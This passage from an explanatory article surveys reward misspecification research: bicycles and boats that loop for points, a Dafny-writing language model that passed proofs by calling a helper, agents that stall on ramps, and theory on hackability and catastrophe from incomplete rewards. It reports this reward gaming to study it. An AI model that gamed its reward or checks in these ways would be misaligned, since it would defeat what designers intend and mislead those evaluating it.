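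For the bicycle, the designers could reward the agent only when it gets closer to the goal than at any earlier point in the ride. A circle with a radius of 30 metres would then earn at most 60c on the first lap and nothing afterwards, while the direct ride would still earn 1,000c. The agent's input would need to include its closest distance so far, or the same movement would earn different amounts for no reason the agent could detect. This record resets with each ride, so the proof doesn't cover this version, but every ride that reaches the goal earns the same total bonus.

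Rewarding an agent only for beating its previous best suits tasks with a goal to reach, but it works much less well when the agent has to maintain a condition. A robot rewarded only for becoming more upright than ever before would get no reward for staying upright.

### Limits that no reward can outweigh

With an ordinary penalty, a large enough reward makes the harm worthwhile. Designers can instead set a limit on the harm and have the agent maximise its return within that limit. A common training method raises the penalty while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. The designer chooses an acceptable crash rate instead of a penalty per crash. This avoids the mistake in the reward function for crossing intersections, which accidentally made one crash in six acceptable.

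These limits apply to averages, so a car limited to 0.01 crashes per trip can crash on one trip in a hundred and still comply. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) argue in *RECREG* that such limits are often unsuitable where safety is critical, and they use a shield, which checks each action before the agent takes it.

Their method trains one policy to earn reward and another, the backup, only to avoid states marked as unsafe. When the first policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup. If the risk is too high, the backup chooses the action instead. The designer sets a total risk for the episode and divides it among the steps, so a total of 5% over 200 steps allows each action a risk of up to 0.025%.

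If the program has an exact model of the environment, the guarantee holds from the first step of training. Otherwise the program has to estimate the risks from experience, and the guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are. Goodall and Belardinelli report that a neural-network version for larger problems reliably reduced violations compared with similar methods, though it did not rule them out.

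All of this depends on someone marking the unsafe states. In the Road Runner experiment, the network that blocked fatal moves failed when the agent found a way to die that was missing from the network's examples. Goodall and Belardinelli's rules can cover sequences of events, so a shield could stop a bicycle from circling by forbidding it to pass the same marker twice before reaching the goal. However, the designer would need to know about the loop already to think of that rule.

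Mathematical proof has the same limitation. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes language models that write programs in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier tries to prove that code meets a written contract. In some problems, the contract mentioned a helper function that already computed the answer. The model learned to call the helper and received full reward. The proofs were valid because the contract did not require the model to compute the answer itself.

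### Charging for side effects

Amodei and colleagues, who gave the example of the robot and the vase, suggested penalising an agent for its effect on its surroundings, so that designers wouldn't have to list everything it shouldn't break. They proposed this as a research direction, not a tested method. The penalty requires a baseline, a description of how the surroundings should look, and the choice of baseline can create new incentives.

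The simplest baseline is the room as it was at the start. Suppose the vacuum cleaner from the first example loses points for every object that is out of its original place. If the owner moves a chair, the machine scores better by pushing it back.

Designers can solve that problem by comparing the room with how it would have looked if the machine had done nothing, because the chair would have moved anyway. But the dirt would also still be on the floor, so cleaning now counts as a side effect. If the machine earns one point for each unit of dirt collected and loses 0.5 for each difference at the end of the shift, cleaning ten squares and stopping earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. Cleaning them and then putting all the dirt back leaves no difference and earns 10, so the penalty meant to prevent damage gives the machine another reason to dump dirt.

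The designer could exempt dirt from a penalty on side effects, but would then be listing things again. The penalty also covers only what it measures. It does not apply to riding in circles, which leaves the surroundings unchanged, and it covers a worn brush or a broken knee only if the comparison includes the machine's own body.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, a method in which the agent treats the written, possibly faulty reward function as evidence and tries to infer from it the reward the designer intended. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because so many of their participants wrote reward functions that were right in some layouts and wrong in others.

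Testing a reward in more than one layout could help designers find such gaps. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. The policy that scores best under this reward is the right one when food and water are in neighbouring corners, but when they are in opposite corners, it is to stay near the water and go hungry.

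A designer could have at least two reasons for giving an agent 0.5 points when it is hungry but not thirsty. The designer may value freedom from thirst for its own sake, or may only want to encourage drinking on the way to the food. Both reasons lead to the same behaviour in the easy layout, so a designer who tested only that layout had no reason to specify which one applied. In the harder layout, an agent that takes the numbers literally stays at the water, but an agent that considered both reasons could notice that they now lead to different behaviour, and ask or act cautiously.

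Such an inference needs an assumption about how people write rewards, and a natural one is that the rewards produce good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. If the designers were thinking of the easy layout, that assumption would have been right for 25 of the 30 participants. The true intention also has to be among the possibilities the method covers. If nobody has represented wear on the knees as something a designer might care about, the agent can't infer that anyone does.

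### Rewards learned from judgements

People can often recognise a good result that they can't define, so designers also train models to judge results, and they use these judgements as the reward. Errors in the judgements then become gaps in the reward function. The endless Pong rallies came from a reward that a network had learned only from comparisons made early in training.

Robots now get such rewards from models that watch video of their attempts. *RoboReward* (2026) tested how well Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, scores progress out of 5. It gave a 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey down on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. It gave a 2 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. A robot trained on the first score gains nothing by letting go of the monkey, and if the toy might roll off the towel, the robot does better to keep holding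 it.

Larger models have not solved this. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that larger models score much like smaller ones in the same family. It traces the weakness partly to the training examples, which are mostly successful attempts and artificially created failures that differ from real ones. Models detect a dropped object far more often than a misplaced one.

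Training on real failures helps with some of these errors. Among the specialised single-camera judges, a model trained on recordings of mistakes and recoveries was the best at detecting when a robot had lost progress. It still missed most cases in which a robot completed part of a task and then undid it. A robot rewarded by such a judge could finish a step, undo it undetected and earn the reward again, as in the vacuum cleaner example.

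## What do these cases show about incomplete reward specification?

Cases like the bicycle's prove that an agent can do something its designers don't want when the reward function leaves out part of what they want. People often conclude that a capable enough agent will end up doing this, but the cases are much weaker evidence that it usually happens, or that it gets worse as agents improve.

### A list without a denominator

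The well-documented case of the CoastRunners boat is enough by itself to refute the idea that a sensible-looking reward guarantees sensible behaviour. Estimating how often such failures happen also requires a count of the agents that behaved well. Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has no such count, because it collects failures that people send in. The same list of 80 failures (an invented figure) could come from 1,000 trained agents, a failure rate of 8%, or from a million, a rate of one in 12,500.

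People submit the failures they notice, and a burning boat is easier to notice than a gear that wears out 10% too fast. The list therefore probably overstates how often reward functions fail spectacularly. It also makes failures look easier to catch than they are, because it leaves out the ones nobody noticed.

The source for some entries is a tweet or a developer's blog, and even researchers change details when they retell these cases. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a bicycle that learned to circle its goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm reported that it circled the starting point.

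The cases also differ in whether a better optimiser would have avoided the failure. The boat earned more reward than it could have by racing, and the language model that padded its solutions with idle steps earned more than it could have by just solving the problem. A better optimiser would have done the same thing more thoroughly. But the Bank Heist player and the wolves that ran into boulders earned less than they could have, and so did the bicycle, at the discount factor its designers probably used. Better optimisation would have prevented those failures, so they are poor support for the claim that more capable agents do worse.

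### What happens to the things left out

Theory can identify conditions under which leaving something out of a reward must do harm, which a list of failures cannot do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants more of each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase together. A robot's reward counts only some of them, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that reward.

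Their example is a content recommendation system. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. The starting values below are invented.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
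|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete reward helps at first. Near the start, giving up a small amount of well-being frees enough resources to raise revenue by about seven times that amount. Once revenue has reached 7 and well-being has dropped to 1, giving up the same amount raises revenue by only a seventh of it. A designer who checked the system partway through would see the reward and the true value rising together.

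Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles anywhere, it settles with every omitted attribute at its lowest possible value. In the table, this leaves the designer only two points worse off than at the start, because no attribute can fall below zero. Their main theorem covers attributes that can fall further. It shows that optimising a fixed incomplete reward will eventually cause any given level of harm or worse, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

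The theorem also requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition, as they do for revenue in the example. But if each extra unit of revenue were worth as much as the last, and always worth more than the well-being it displaced, the designer could safely leave well-being out of the reward.

The soccer robots' knees fit this model fairly well. Harder steps and kicks brought more reward but damaged gears, which the reward function didn't account for. However, the loss was limited, since a broken gear can't get any more broken. The bicycle doesn't fit because the model assumes that the reward is accurate about the attributes it includes, whereas the one-sided bonus measured progress incorrectly.

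### A test that nearly every reward fails

Skalse and colleagues test for hackability by looking for a change of policy that raises one return and lowers the other. This test also covers the kind of error in the bicycle case. In their example of a cleaning robot, the owner could safely forget to reward cleaning the kitchen, provided the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. The result changes if the robot may also act at random.

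Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. Its average reward is 0.9, because the incomplete reward counts only the attic, but its value to the owner is 1.9. A second policy always cleans the attic and never the kitchen, so its reward and its value are both 1. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the reward by 0.1 and lowers the value to the owner by 0.9, so leaving out the kitchen, which was harmless before, now makes the reward hackable.

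Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return. (Their abstract mentions only the constant reward, but the theorem allows both.)

The argument is simplest when an agent can choose between policies at random at the start and then follow the chosen one throughout. Two unhackable rewards must share a best policy and a worst one, unless one of the rewards is constant. Suppose that under the true reward, some other policy is worth as much as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best policy and a 40% chance of the worst, but that under the proxy it is worth only a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance of the worst. Switching from that policy to a gamble with equal chances of the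 best and worst would raise the proxy return and lower the true one. For the rewards to be unhackable, the two percentages must therefore match for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

A harder proof extends the result to policies that choose afresh in each state. The result still holds when only policies close to the best one are considered, or only policies that seldom act at random. For a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable pair of reward functions always exists. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is unhackable over a set of two policies, the best one under the repaired reward and a reference policy, but the guarantee does not cover any other policy.

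The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. Skalse and colleagues also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that no agent would find. For example, a reward for clean dishes counts as hackable because a policy exists that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find it.

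The bicycle's one-sided bonus fails this test. The penalty for falling, which taught the same agent to balance, also fails if its designers cared even slightly about riding straight. Hackability alone therefore doesn't distinguish rewards that went wrong from rewards that worked. A potential-based bonus passes the test because it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

### A reward for the step before the goal

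Marklund and colleagues studied the narrower mistake of rewarding a means to an end as though it were an end in itself. Their example has three states, which can be illustrated with an invented story about a delivery robot. The robot waits for parcels, and on each step there is a 1% chance that one arrives. It loses one point for carrying the parcel to the customer's door. There it can hand the parcel over, gain 20 points and go back to waiting, or it can keep holding the parcel and lose another point on each step.

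The designer notices that a robot at the door is one step from a delivery and gives that state a reward of 1 instead of −1.

| Policy | True reward per step | Reward per step with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over every parcel | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stand at the door for ever | −1 | 1 |

The designer's bonus of 1 makes standing at the door the best policy, although it is the worst policy under the true reward. Any bonus above about 0.2, or 1% of the reward for a delivery, would have the same effect. But if a parcel arrived every 15 steps on average instead of every 100, the threshold would be 1.25 and the designer's bonus would be harmless.

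The mistake is dangerous when the agent can rarely reach the real reward and can stay indefinitely in a promising state that is worth little in itself. The bicycle met both conditions, since the goal was a kilometre away and it could make progress on every lap. Marklund and colleagues compare average rewards without discounting. Leaving out discounting made a large difference for the bicycle but makes none for the parcel robot. Even at γ = 0.99, standing at the door is worth 100 and handing over parcels about 41, because the robot can collect the bonus without moving.

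People can introduce the same mistake without writing a reward. If they compare short clips of behaviour, they will probably favour the robot at the door over the robot that is still waiting, because the first is about to deliver something. A standard method of learning rewards treats each choice as a judgement of the clip itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the method learns how promising each state is rather than how good it is, and in their example this leads the agent to stop at the door.

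Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work.

### The case for calling them ordinary bugs

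A designer could accept the mathematics and still regard the known cases as ordinary bugs, because somebody saw the agent misbehave, worked out why and changed a few lines of code. Subtracting reward for each metre the bicycle moved away from the goal would have been enough. Skalse and colleagues, whose theorem implies that almost every reward is hackable, wrote in 2022 that designers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy expect disaster from much more capable agents, but they grant in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that most known examples are benign and that designers can typically modify the objective.

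Theory also supports this view. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, harm is unlimited only if the reward never changes. They also analyse a case in which a person regularly checks the state of the world and writes a new reward each time, counting the attributes that currently matter most. In the recommendation example, those are revenue and quality at the start. When all four attributes reach 5, they matter equally, and the person can switch the system off with the true value at its maximum of 20.

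They prove that each round leaves the person better off if the robot changes the world slowly enough between reviews and wastes nothing. A wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The person also has to be able to observe all the attributes, including those missing from the reward.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to legal contracts. It accepts that misalignment is sometimes just a design error, as some disputes come from badly drafted contracts. But it argues that a perfect reward is routinely impossible to write, for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. Some things are too hard to measure or enforce, and drafters sometimes leave a gap on purpose, expecting a court with better information to fill it later. No court fills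 gaps in a reward function while an agent is training, so a gap has the same effect whether or not the designer meant to leave it.

The main weakness of the "ordinary bugs" view is that it depends on somebody noticing the bug. Anyone could see the bicycle going in circles. But more than half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment submitted a faulty reward function after an hour of testing, and only a calculation revealed that published reward functions for cars tolerated frequent crashes. The view is strongest where designers can watch the agent and measure the result separately from the reward.

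### Do stronger agents find more gaps?

The opposing view is that any finite reward function leaves gaps, and that better optimisation will find them even after designers have fixed the obvious ones. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with agents that are small by current standards. They used four simulations: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these simulations, each paired with a "true" reward that the agent never received. They then trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

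| Flaw in the reward | Rewards tested | True reward fell as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredients, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| A different measure of the same aim | 4 | 3 |
| Right measure, taken in only part of the system | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Suppose ten cars travel at 25 metres per second after the merge, for an average of 25. If the tenth car stays stopped on the ramp and the other nine travel at 30, the average rises to 27, even though the tenth car never completes its journey.

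In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. Checking that the two rewards were correlated would not have been enough either, because they were correlated in most of the tasks, including some that failed. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

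These results support the view that stronger agents exploit flaws more, but less firmly than "five out of nine" suggests. The researchers wrote the flaws, so the fraction is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. They also decided what counted as the true reward. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The researchers counted this as a failure because early restrictions are politically damaging, and the agent's reward did not account for that.

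In the diabetes case, similarly, the larger network reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true reward was the cost of treatment, and Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. For the safer treatment to cost more overall, it must have used over 4,200 extra units for every visit it prevented. A patient who couldn't afford the insulin would call that a failure, but one with good insurance might not.

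In Riverraid, when the task was to survive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks did better on both the flawed reward and the true one. Greater skill can therefore help even under a flawed reward, if it also serves the true aim. Longer training can also increase skill, but with a different flawed reward in the same game, which put too little weight on flying smoothly, it first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

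Marklund and colleagues (2026) give the most ambitious version of the argument. They consider an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for a fixed reward based on outcomes. They compare two extremes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot that maximises a random reward function would rearrange the world in some arbitrary way, and almost any such arrangement would be terrible for people. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two outcomes.

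A written reward is better than a random one because it carries information about what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues measure that information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. They prove that, under their conditions, a safe reward would need an impractically large number of bits. The roughly 5,500 comparisons behind the endless Pong rallies could convey at most about 5,500 bits.

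In this model, competence makes an agent dangerous, though an agent with the right amount of it produces valuable results. The proof requires that the agent optimise a fixed reward almost perfectly, and that nearly all arbitrary goals be bad for people when such an agent pursues them. It doesn't cover agents that learn by imitating people's actions, or rewards that designers keep revising. The bicycle and boat cases can't show whether far more capable systems will meet these conditions, because neither agent came close to meeting them.

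### Good behaviour from a wrong reward

A wrong reward doesn't always produce wrong behaviour. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents by offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. In many runs they replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1.

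On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, agents trained on these wrong rewards often did much better than the behaviour in the recordings, and some did better than agents trained on the true reward. The result for the reversed reward is the most surprising, because that reward penalises good hopping. An agent trained on it should fall over at once, since ending the episode early limits its losses, but these agents stayed up for longer.

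Li and colleagues found two causes. First, offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low value to actions that lead to situations outside the recordings, because the recordings contain no evidence about what happens there. Second, a Hopper recording ends when the robot falls, so the longest recordings show the best hopping. An agent that tries to stay in familiar situations for as long as possible therefore has to hop well, whatever the reward. For the runs with wrong rewards, the researchers had also removed the final steps, in which the robot falls, from the Hopper recordings, so the agent had no example of a fall ending its losses.

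The effect disappeared when the recordings were less helpful. On another simulated robot, HalfCheetah, every recording lasts 1,000 steps whether the robot runs well or badly, and robots trained with wrong rewards mostly just imitated the recordings. The reward also mattered more when the recordings came from many different policies, because a robot could then stay within what the recordings covered in many ways, including bad ones.

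An offline agent trained on recordings of successful bicycle rides might therefore reach the goal even with the one-sided bonus, because endless circling would take it outside the recordings. The real agent learned by trial and error, so nothing kept it from circling. But Li and colleagues warn that if recordings favour the wrong behaviour, even a correct reward may not produce the right one. For example, an agent trained only on recordings of bicycles going in circles could hardly learn to ride straight.

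### Does the agent want the reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it is usually a mistake to describe an agent like the boat as wanting points. Training uses reward to change the agent, but the agent need not end up pursuing reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

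Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens whatever in the network recognises rubbish and moves it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened any tendency to seek the button.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for whatever comes with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected animals for passing on their genes without making that their aim.

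He also questions the theorems that guarantee a best policy in the long run. They typically require an agent to try every action in every state. An agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

This fits the bicycle quite well. The agent's inputs described its balance and the location of the goal, but not the reward. If its designers had stopped training and switched off the bonus, it would have kept circling. But Turner limits his argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly. The bicycle agent chose actions by comparing estimates of their future reward, so it was closer to a reward optimiser than the agents he has in mind.

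Turner allows for exceptions. An agent trained on many different tasks might come to pursue reward because it is the one thing the tasks have in common. Language models, which he had not analysed, are a harder case for his argument because they are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. A simple training method could also produce a network that makes its own plans, which might aim at reward.

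Even if his argument is right, the boat's behaviour is still a failure, because it misses the finish whether it is pursuing points or has only acquired a habit of hitting targets. But the two explanations predict different behaviour when circumstances change. If someone added a button worth 1,000 points to a vacuum cleaner, a reward optimiser that understood the button would press it and ignore the floor, whereas a machine that training had only shaped to collect dirt would keep collecting it, and might still dump it out to collect it again.

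Turner advises designers to ask what each reward strengthens in the agent, instead of looking for a reward that is safe to maximise. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid worlds show why designers should ask this, since three agents there learned to loop under a bonus that left the best policy unchanged. But it still matters whether a reward is safe to maximise, since a calculation before training would have shown that an agent could gain reward by looping under their one-sided bonus.
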